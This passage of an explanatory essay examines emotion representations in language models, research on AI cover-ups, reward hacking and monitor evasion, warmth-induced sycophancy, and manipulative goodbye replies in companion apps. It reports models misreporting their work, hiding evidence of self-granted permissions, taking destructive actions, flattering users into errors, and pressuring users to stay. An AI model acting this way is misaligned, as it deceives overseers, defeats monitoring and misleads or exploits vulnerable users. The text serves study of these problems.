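Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, a model steered towards it should have looked desperate. This assumes that an emotion that controls behaviour must also be visible, but a hidden frustration counter could control how a vacuum cleaner behaves. At one point, Peiris says that steering with "desperate" changed the tone of the text but not the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with cheating increasing while the text in some cases stayed composed.

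The situational hypothesis is attractive mainly because it explains every case with one mechanism, which is that the model acted in the way typical of its situation. It was stuck when it cheated and had a clear path when it destroyed files. Peiris objects that a supporter of functional emotions can always name a different emotion for each kind of misconduct, which makes that hypothesis hard to refute. But the situational hypothesis is also hard to refute, because one can just as easily name a different situation for each kind after seeing what the model did.

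The hypotheses also overlap more than they seem to. "Few options left" is close to what EMA calls low control, and an EMA agent acts on such appraisals, not on the emotion's name. It would fit Peiris's description of a system driven by its situation, yet Marsella and Gratch call it a model of emotion. The real disagreement is over whether emotion concepts cover everything relevant about the model's situation. Whether anyone is watching is not one of EMA's appraisal variables, and no common emotion word stands for it, but it matters a great deal when a model is hiding something.

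### The test that Peiris proposes

In two sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and arranged for the evidence to delete itself. In the other, it had been told not to read certain records but found the answer to its task in a search that was accidentally too broad. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

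Anthropic's researchers examined both sessions with two other tools. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activity into features that each tend to respond to one idea, and an activation verbalizer describes the activity in words. Features for concealment, cheating and manipulation were active. In the session about permissions, the verbalizer's descriptions showed growing excitement while the model worked out how to get round the restriction, and then switched to phrases such as "cleanup to avoid detection". The system card gives no emotion readings for either session.

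Peiris asks Anthropic to measure the emotion vectors during both the excitement and the cover-up. If emotions drive the behaviour, the vectors should stay active throughout. If they only reflect the situation, they should respond to the excitement and then become inactive while the concealment features remain strong. Peiris also wants the features measured during the failed tasks. If a feature for cheating becomes active before "desperate" or together with it, desperation is probably a side effect of the situation.

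A third check needs only arithmetic on existing vectors. Anthropic had compared a feature for unsafe and risky code with all the emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all unpleasant and intense. "Hateful" was among the closest, but its cosine similarity to the feature was only 0.13, so less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017) lies along that vector. Several emotion vectors together might account for more, but no single emotion reading seems to capture most of this safety-relevant feature. Peiris suggests the same calculation for the concealment features.

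A flat emotion reading during a cover-up would show that emotion monitors miss planned deceit, which is what developers most need to know. Desperation could still affect a model under pressure. The timing test is less informative because a model may represent cheating as a possibility well before anything pushes it to cheat.

Non-emotional features can also mislead a monitor. In another session, Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials it had not been given. When the researchers greatly weakened the risky-code feature, the model did its task by ordinary means, without considering a search for credentials. When they strengthened the feature, the model also searched less, because it called the task unsafe and refused. A high reading can therefore come from a model that is about to break a rule or refuse a task.

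Still, such features were useful during training, when the researchers flagged transcripts in which features for ideas such as deception, reward hacking or distress were unusually active. In one transcript, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had removed the deletion tool, so the model emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame became active as it planned this. Guilt disables the weapons in Arkin's helicopter, but here the feature did not stop the model and only helped the researchers decide where to look.

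Destructive behaviour has continued in later models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. A monitor could watch for that awareness directly, regardless of the emotion that accompanies it.

### Predicting cheating and preventing it

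Even a reliable warning signal may not help change what a model does. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes one person's experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. LessWrong, the forum where it was posted, automatically rejected it under a ban on work written with language models, but the results are detailed enough to consider. The model had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could keep trying or fake success by a forbidden method. The experimenter steered the model along a combination of "calm" and "confident" and ran each version 50 times.

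| Way of cheating | No steering | Towards calm and confident | Away from calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a false "verified" flag | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copying a stored answer | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Reporting a false success to a website | 56% | 43% | not tested |

The same push towards calm confidence made one form of cheating more common and another much rarer. A developer who had tested only one of the two tasks would have either concluded that confidence is dangerous or recommended it, depending on the task.

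The experimenter then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's activity whether a response involves cheating. The probe separated cheating from honest responses well within a single version of the test. To check whether the pattern of activity it detected helped cause the cheating, the experimenter subtracted that pattern while the model wrote. Two Claude models graded the responses. Cheating did not change on average by one model's grades and fell nine points by the other's, with nearly all of the drop in one of six comparisons. A large and general effect is unlikely, although each comparison was too small to rule out a 20-point effect on its own and the graders agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating.

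This does not contradict the results from Claude, because the experimenter suppressed a probe for cheating and did not try suppressing "desperate". It does show that a reading can predict misconduct without giving anyone a way to prevent it. Another set of probes, which read the model's activity before it began to answer, worked well on the versions of the test they had been trained on but did little better than chance on a version not used in training. A monitor that had passed its trials could likewise fail on an unfamiliar task.

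One result supports Peiris. The experimenter made another vector from stories about AI agents acting with or without permission, and removed its overlap with "calm". Pushing the model away from this vector cut cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine versions of the test. Whether an agent has permission is a fact about its situation, so here steering with a non-emotional vector reduced cheating at least as well as steering with an emotional one.

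### Training a model to hide the signal

If a developer penalises a model for writing "this is getting desperate", the phrase will probably disappear, but the desperation may remain, merely masked. Sofroniew and colleagues see a wider risk that such "learned deception" could spread to other behaviour. The developer would then have removed a warning sign and perhaps taught the model to conceal things more generally.

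An experiment at OpenAI gives the warning some support. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but had learned to hide its intention. The parallel is imperfect because the experiment penalised talk of cheating, not talk of feelings, but it shows that penalising what a model writes can hide misconduct without ending it.

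Mythos Preview's text is already an unreliable guide to its emotion readings. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and compared the emotion in its answers with the emotion vectors. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. In one answer, the model wrote that it felt something like resistance, "not distress exactly", and a grader saw little sign of depression, but the vectors for depression were far above average. Features for faked emotion were also active in some answers, but they clustered around sentences about "performing contentment" and may only have reflected the topic.

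Earlier Claude models became increasingly distressed when a user kept criticising them, while recent ones stay composed. The transcripts alone cannot show whether training made the models calmer or only taught them to express less distress. Emotion readings could help answer that, as long as nobody trains the model on the readings. A developer who rewarded a low "desperate" reading might get a model that cheats without raising that reading. Anthropic's researchers say they never used the features they monitored in Mythos Preview as a direct training signal.

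### What developers now monitor

Reward hacking can now be detected more directly than through emotion readings. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it as it happens. These probes in effect provide a non-emotional baseline for judging a monitor that tracks desperation. If they catch every case that the "desperate" reading catches, the reading adds nothing to detection. Emotion readings would be most valuable if they rose before the model began to consider cheating.

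Other researchers translate a model's activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information, but the training does not directly require the description to be true. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor limited to emotion words would have trouble expressing that belief, which is the kind of gap Peiris predicts.

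In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore turned from trying to explain models completely towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including these monitors.

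## Language models trained to sound warm

Reading or steering emotion vectors requires access to a model's internal activity. Developers who want a friendlier chatbot usually just train it on friendlier replies. They intend to change only the tone of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether the content stays the same.

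### Rewriting 3,667 replies

The researchers started with 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply more warmly while keeping its meaning and facts. In their instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told it to offer "sincere reassurance and encouragement", validate the user's feelings, write in the tone of a trusted friend and avoid emojis.

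Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on the new replies, which means that they gave finished models some further training on a small set of examples. The models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. An automatic score tracked how warm they became:

warmth = log [ P(reply | "My friend said") / P(reply | "The stranger said") ]

P is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the reply after those opening words. The full score uses several speakers of each kind, such as a mentor and an examiner. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models at that point. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer.

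### More errors, especially for sad users

The original and warm models answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warm training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average across all models and tasks was 7.4.

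The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes how models answered when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but one trained to sound warm began its answer by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, expressing a feeling, an attitude to the model or a false belief.

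| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The warm models' extra errors were fewest with users who admired or deferred to them, which suggests that the errors were more a response to users' apparent fragility than to praise.

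Standard tests would not have detected most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but the researchers still found a rise of 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

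### Was it the warmth?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Compared with the original models, the cold models had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

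This is good evidence that the training process itself is not the cause, but a cold reply is not quite a non-emotional comparison, because learning to be direct and concise may help a model state the right answer. A model trained on the original, unaltered replies is a cleaner comparison.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on three small models in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used. The table shows how much each score changed after training on the original replies and after training on warm ones.

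| Model | Common misconceptions, points: original / warm | Trivia, points: original / warm | Counselling quality, out of 5: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −0.22 / +0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −0.91 / +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −0.36 / +0.94 |

Training on the original replies hurt performance on misconceptions at least as much as training on warm ones did. On trivia, warmth hurt the performance of two models and improved that of the third. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

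That is convincing for small models, but the three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were all much larger, and they lost little or no accuracy. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training makes them warm. Settling this would require training a large model on the original replies, which neither team did.

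### Why a tone can change an answer

People who want to seem kind soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting a struggling friend, so comforting phrases and agreement often occur together in the text language models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore expected that training a model to use more comforting phrases would also make it agree more. They also suggest that people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict.

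Neither explanation is established, but one further result fits both. The researchers instructed three unmodified models to be warm, and performance often fell, by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. An instruction doesn't erase anything a model has learned, so these models presumably still had the right answers but gave them less often. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

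Warmth in these models therefore affects their behavior as well as their tone, although nobody designed it to. The omelette robot's sad face did not affect its grip on the egg because separate programs controlled the face and the hand. In a language model, the same network produces both the tone and the facts. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from sycophancy likewise made it harsher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

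OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised almost any idea uncritically and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

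OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often marks a bad reply, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

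The model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' reactions. This was a poor way to decide, because a model that flatters its users will do well in any trial that asks whether they like it.

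By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat personality or honesty problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, to try some models with volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes.

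The episode supports the idea that human approval teaches models to agree, because the new signal rewarded approval. It is weaker evidence about warm wording, since OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of each change's effect.

### Do people believe a warm chatbot more?

A wrong answer does more harm if people accept it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could check its answers online. For half of them, the chatbot gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

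When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = .03). Someone who would have accepted 40% of a neutral chatbot's mistakes would accept about 58% of a warm one's. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but it narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people agree more whether the chatbot was right or wrong, rather than helping them judge when to trust it. It did not significantly change how often people checked the answers or how many questions they got right.

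Warm training could mislead users more often both by increasing a chatbot's errors and by making users more likely to accept them. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and a user accepts 40% of those wrong answers, so the user is misled on 8% of questions. If warm training raises the error rate to 27% and the warm tone raises acceptance of wrong answers to 58%, the user is misled on about 16% of questions. No experiment has measured the two effects together, so this is only a rough guide.

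In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers trusted 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot that behaved like a friend, significantly more than from a neutral one. Even trained people can evidently rely too much on a friendly chatbot, and in this case their patients would be harmed. Smaller changes of tone may matter less. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people trusted a pessimistic chatbot 0.22 points less than an optimistic one, and style of speech explained under 2% of the differences in trust.

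Warmth can also make an assistant less persuasive. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people read experts' advice to set aside money for the risks of a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The most persuasive version was neutral and didn't mention the person's background. Adding only greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm assistant that also tailored its explanations to the person's job or hobbies was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

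Style hardly affected the decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. The researchers suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are unsure of an answer. They add that these people may not have cared enough to feel unsure, since they had nothing personal at stake. They also suspect that people saw the praise as an attempt to persuade them.

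### Agreement persuades more than friendliness

A chatbot can flatter people by agreeing with them in a flat tone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separated agreement from warmth of tone in an experiment with 804 people. Each person imagined being in a dispute where most readers of an online forum had judged them to be wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or did not, written in either a friendly or a machine-like style.

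People whose side the AI took rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly style made no difference to these judgements, but it did affect how people saw the AI. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those whose side it took rated themselves about one point more in the right, trusted the AI 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. People called this AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the AI that disagreed with them.

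A chatbot that agrees with its users may even earn more trust when it is less friendly. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They trusted it more when it shifted its opinion towards theirs in a neutral tone, but found it less authentic and trusted it less when it also paid them compliments. The compliments apparently made people notice the flattery. Developers who respond to complaints about sycophancy by removing praise and emojis could therefore make a chatbot more effective at misleading users.

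### Warm and accurate together

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suggest training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Some experiments have had partial success with other methods. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning made all the tested models warmer and safer, but general knowledge declined modestly.

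Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on 4,803 examples resembling the tasks in the tests. In one version of the examples, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The uniformly warm models lost at most 3 points on trivia and at most 2 on misconceptions and multiple-choice medical questions, though Qwen lost 6 on a separate test of medical reasoning. Training on similar questions probably limited these losses.

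However, another test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Uniform warmth lowered honesty scores by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. When tone was matched to the task, honesty fell by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek but rose by 20 in Qwen. A warm model can evidently keep its knowledge and still contradict it under pressure. Matching the tone also raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers, but only from 4% to 10%.

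A cold manner also has drawbacks. Training on the original, unwarmed replies made all three models worse at answering people who had written to a counsellor, while training on warm replies made them better. GPT-4o scored the answers, so the results don't show whether anyone in distress felt better or worse. Shi and colleagues also added expressions of emotion to medical questions, and the original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the person to a crisis service without answering the question. Someone desperate about a sick child needs that answer even if they also need the service.

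### Newer models

Sycophancy persisted after OpenAI withdrew the update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the withdrawal. According to Stanford (2026), all 11 endorsed users' actions more often than people did, on average 49% more often in everyday disputes and requests for advice.

Neither Cheng's team nor Ibrahim's tested a model released in 2026, and Shi and colleagues used small or older ones, so their results cannot show how much the newest models have improved. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes. When Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that would mislead a chatbot in their 199-person experiment, current models could answer most of the questions that earlier ones had got wrong, so the team had to write five of the six themselves. That leaves fewer errors for a warm tone to make believable, but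 a model that can answer a question correctly may still agree with a sad user who gets it wrong. Many small developers will also go on making companion and counselling chatbots by fine-tuning existing models, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and few are likely to test how the added warmth affects the answers.

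## Companion apps that appeal to feelings to keep users, and the laws that answer them

Replika, Character.ai and their competitors sell warm conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a confidant, and they earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising. When a user types "I'm heading off now", the company benefits if they keep talking. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes this as a moment that any company earning from engagement is tempted to exploit. Some companion apps have millions of users, so an emotional appeal at that moment could reach far more people than NAO's scripted plea, which worked on a few students in Duisburg.

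### What six apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

They then tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to simulate a user. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations. Two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

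| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | none |

Without Flourish, a wellness app, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) were manipulative. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth portrayed the chatbot as hurt or needy, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. About 16% played on the fear of missing out, for example by offering a selfie. Another 13% described holding the user back, often by the arm, and a few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies combined two tactics.

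The paper calls these farewells "real", although a language model wrote the user's side. This matters little, because the apps' replies were real. It matters more that the researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, many of which were written by users. A character may protest when a user says goodbye because its author made it jealous.

The 37% is also a share of goodbyes, not of conversations. If users say goodbye in 11 to 23% of conversations, about 4 to 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply. The estimate is rough because the two figures mostly come from different apps, but even 4% of conversations would affect many people on an app with millions of users.

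### How long people stayed, and why

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and got one of six fixed replies. They could leave right away or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies as if it came from a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

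| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Inclination to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
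| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but that figure compares 3.6 messages with almost none. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds. Nobody has tested whether these replies still work on someone who has seen them every night for a month.

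Pleading need was the least effective of the five tactics, adding only 26 seconds. The most effective reply, "one more thing", hardly expresses an emotion, and a banking app could use it. The ranking may not hold for other wordings, because the experiment used only one sentence for each tactic, and a promise of news invites an answer while "take care" does not. Still, the results don't support the idea that simulated emotion keeps people talking longer than a hint that there is more to say.

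People also rated how they felt just after the reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed for "one more thing". Angrier people sent more messages and more words but didn't stay longer, because they mostly sent a short protest ("weirdo...") and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

Such ratings cannot prove what caused people to stay, but a further experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence. Compared with a neutral farewell, the promise of "one more thing" raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but changed enjoyment by no more than two points. The promise worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on a bond with the chatbot.

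These people stayed because they expected to learn something, which weakens the defense a company could make that people like long sessions. The researchers had written the line in advance, so Jessie had nothing in particular to tell them. The line was a false promise, and it exploited a habit of mind that usually serves people well. However, the researchers asked whether going on seemed likely to be fun, not whether it had been. Some people may have enjoyed the extra minute, and the experiment does not show that anyone regretted it.

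Politeness also helped keep people talking, as the media equation would predict. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about 75% of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person answered Jessie's repeated pleas with "You take care of yourself too".

Users can protect themselves if they notice the manipulation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they suspected manipulation. But the needy line made people much readier to quit the app, while "one more thing" did not. A company that followed both sets of numbers would drop the needy line and keep "one more thing". De Freitas makes a similar point in an interview, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), calling the tactics that people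 fail to notice "particularly pernicious".

### Sixteen romances

The people in these experiments did not know Jessie beforehand. By contrast, Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, mostly between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat logs. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to describe the same 16 people, explains that the researchers deliberately included relationships with general-purpose chatbots. Six participants had been in such a relationship, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

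When one woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. Another had to assure her companion every morning that she loved it, but it kept expressing doubt. A student told ChatGPT, which was playing his girlfriend, that he was tired of studying, and it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who used the app BIMOBIMO said that her companion blocked her when they argued, and that winning it back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more.

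Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns. These patterns exploit people's impulse to form and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The category is older than chatbots and includes pop-up windows with messages of disappointment when a customer declines an offer.

A sample of sixteen people is enough to show that these things happen, but not how often. Dramatic episodes may be over-represented, because the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted publicly about their relationships and participants chose which excerpts to share. But some participants may have been too embarrassed to share the worst episodes.

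It is harder to show that the episodes fit the definition. Chen and Hiniker write that the companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but we cannot tell from interviews and chat logs what a designer intended. The companion that threatened suicide was made by a user and based on a mentally ill character in a book. Its threat also left the woman scared to try another AI relationship, so it did little to help the product. The quarrel that led to a payment screen is a better example because the company stood to gain from it directly, though the only evidence for it is one woman's account.

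Some of the companions' behaviour was also kinder than the category suggests. When a woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and meet people, it agreed that she should, which was good advice. It then added that until then she always had her Replika, which gave her a reason to put off going.

### An emotion model, or only emotional text?

An appraisal agent such as EMA would be sad about a goodbye only if the goodbye frustrated one of its goals. In a companion app, the company has such a goal, though the chatbot may not. In the Jessie experiment, the researchers wrote the needy line in advance, so it expressed no actual need, but people still stayed. The audit found the same tactics after four exchanges with a new user, too early for the chatbot to have formed anything like an attachment.

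Real companion apps run on language models, which may well represent the emotion of the character they are playing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. Such a representation could make a clingy reply more likely, though nobody has measured this in a companion app. It would still differ from missing someone. One of the women in Chen and Hiniker's study reopened an app after several years, and her companion wrote that it had missed her, but a language model computes nothing between messages, so it could not have missed her while she was away.

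These apps therefore seem to use emotion mainly for display. If an engineer found and removed an emotion representation, the app would probably still say "one more thing", because that line does not depend on emotion. The underlying fault is whatever leads the app to answer a goodbye with a reason to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know what causes these replies. Developers may instruct the chatbot to prolong conversations, which would be deliberate manipulation. They may train it on engagement, a badly chosen target that could lead it to discover the tactics without anyone writing them down, much as training on thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o more flattering. Or the model may be imitating the many lovers in fiction who beg someone not to go, and the company failed to test for it. A company could find out by giving the same model neutral instructions and counting these replies again.

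The audit does not settle whether money, an obvious possible cause, explains the manipulative replies. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no paid extras at the time, produced none, but it also differs from the others in being built for mental health. Among the apps that carried advertising, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, but Chai had the lowest of the five apps other than Flourish, lower even than Replika, which had no advertising. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Whatever first caused the problem, a company that knows about it and leaves it in place is choosing to let it continue.

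### What Replika's founder answers

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika and ran it until early 2025, told Fortune (2023) that because the company earned its money from subscriptions, it did not try to maximise engagement. She said it tried to nudge users towards real people, and she called it "really dangerous" for rivals to keep users talking for as long as possible. Two years later, the audit found manipulation in 31% of Replika's replies to a goodbye. Subscriptions remove the reason to maximise the time users spend in the app, but customers who feel needed are less likely to cancel.

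Kuyda accepted in an interview with Rödder (2026), *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, that responsibility lies with the founders of companion apps. But she opposed legal regulation and wanted the industry to develop standards with researchers. She also said that, as far as the company knew, only a small number of people used Replika for romance. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas's earlier research put the share at about half.

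Replika now states on its website that it wants to help users "flourish in real life" and will nudge them to contact the people they know. None of these statements addresses how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. A company can mean well and still have a chatbot that replies badly, especially if nobody wrote the replies on purpose, so the most useful answer from any of the five companies would be its own count of how its chatbots respond to a goodbye.

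### Laws that tell users they are talking to a machine

Many American states have passed laws on companion chatbots without waiting for industry standards. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of 12 states. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

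The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 243*, usually called SB 243, in 2025. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), explains that the law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, but excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do and not on how a company advertises it, the law could also cover general-purpose chatbots like those that six of Chen and Hiniker's participants fell in love with.

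The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before they voted on a bill on companion chatbots, identifies emotional manipulation as the risk the bill addresses. The bill's main remedy is disclosure. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human, and must always tell users they know are minors. According to California Legislature documents, companies must also report each year on their suicide-prevention procedures from July 2027, and people injured by a breach can sue.

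SB 243 therefore regulates what a companion displays and one especially serious effect on users, the risk of suicide, but not the purpose of the companion's emotional appeals. The same is true of New York's companion law, which requires disclosure and a procedure for handling suicide risk. Unlike most other companion laws, it has no additional rules for minors.

Disclosure is a weak remedy for manipulative farewells. A companion could comply fully with a disclosure rule and still tell users that it needs them to stay. Everyone who talked to Jessie knew that it was a chatbot, and the replies still worked. One of the men in Chen and Hiniker's study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it does not change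 how they respond.

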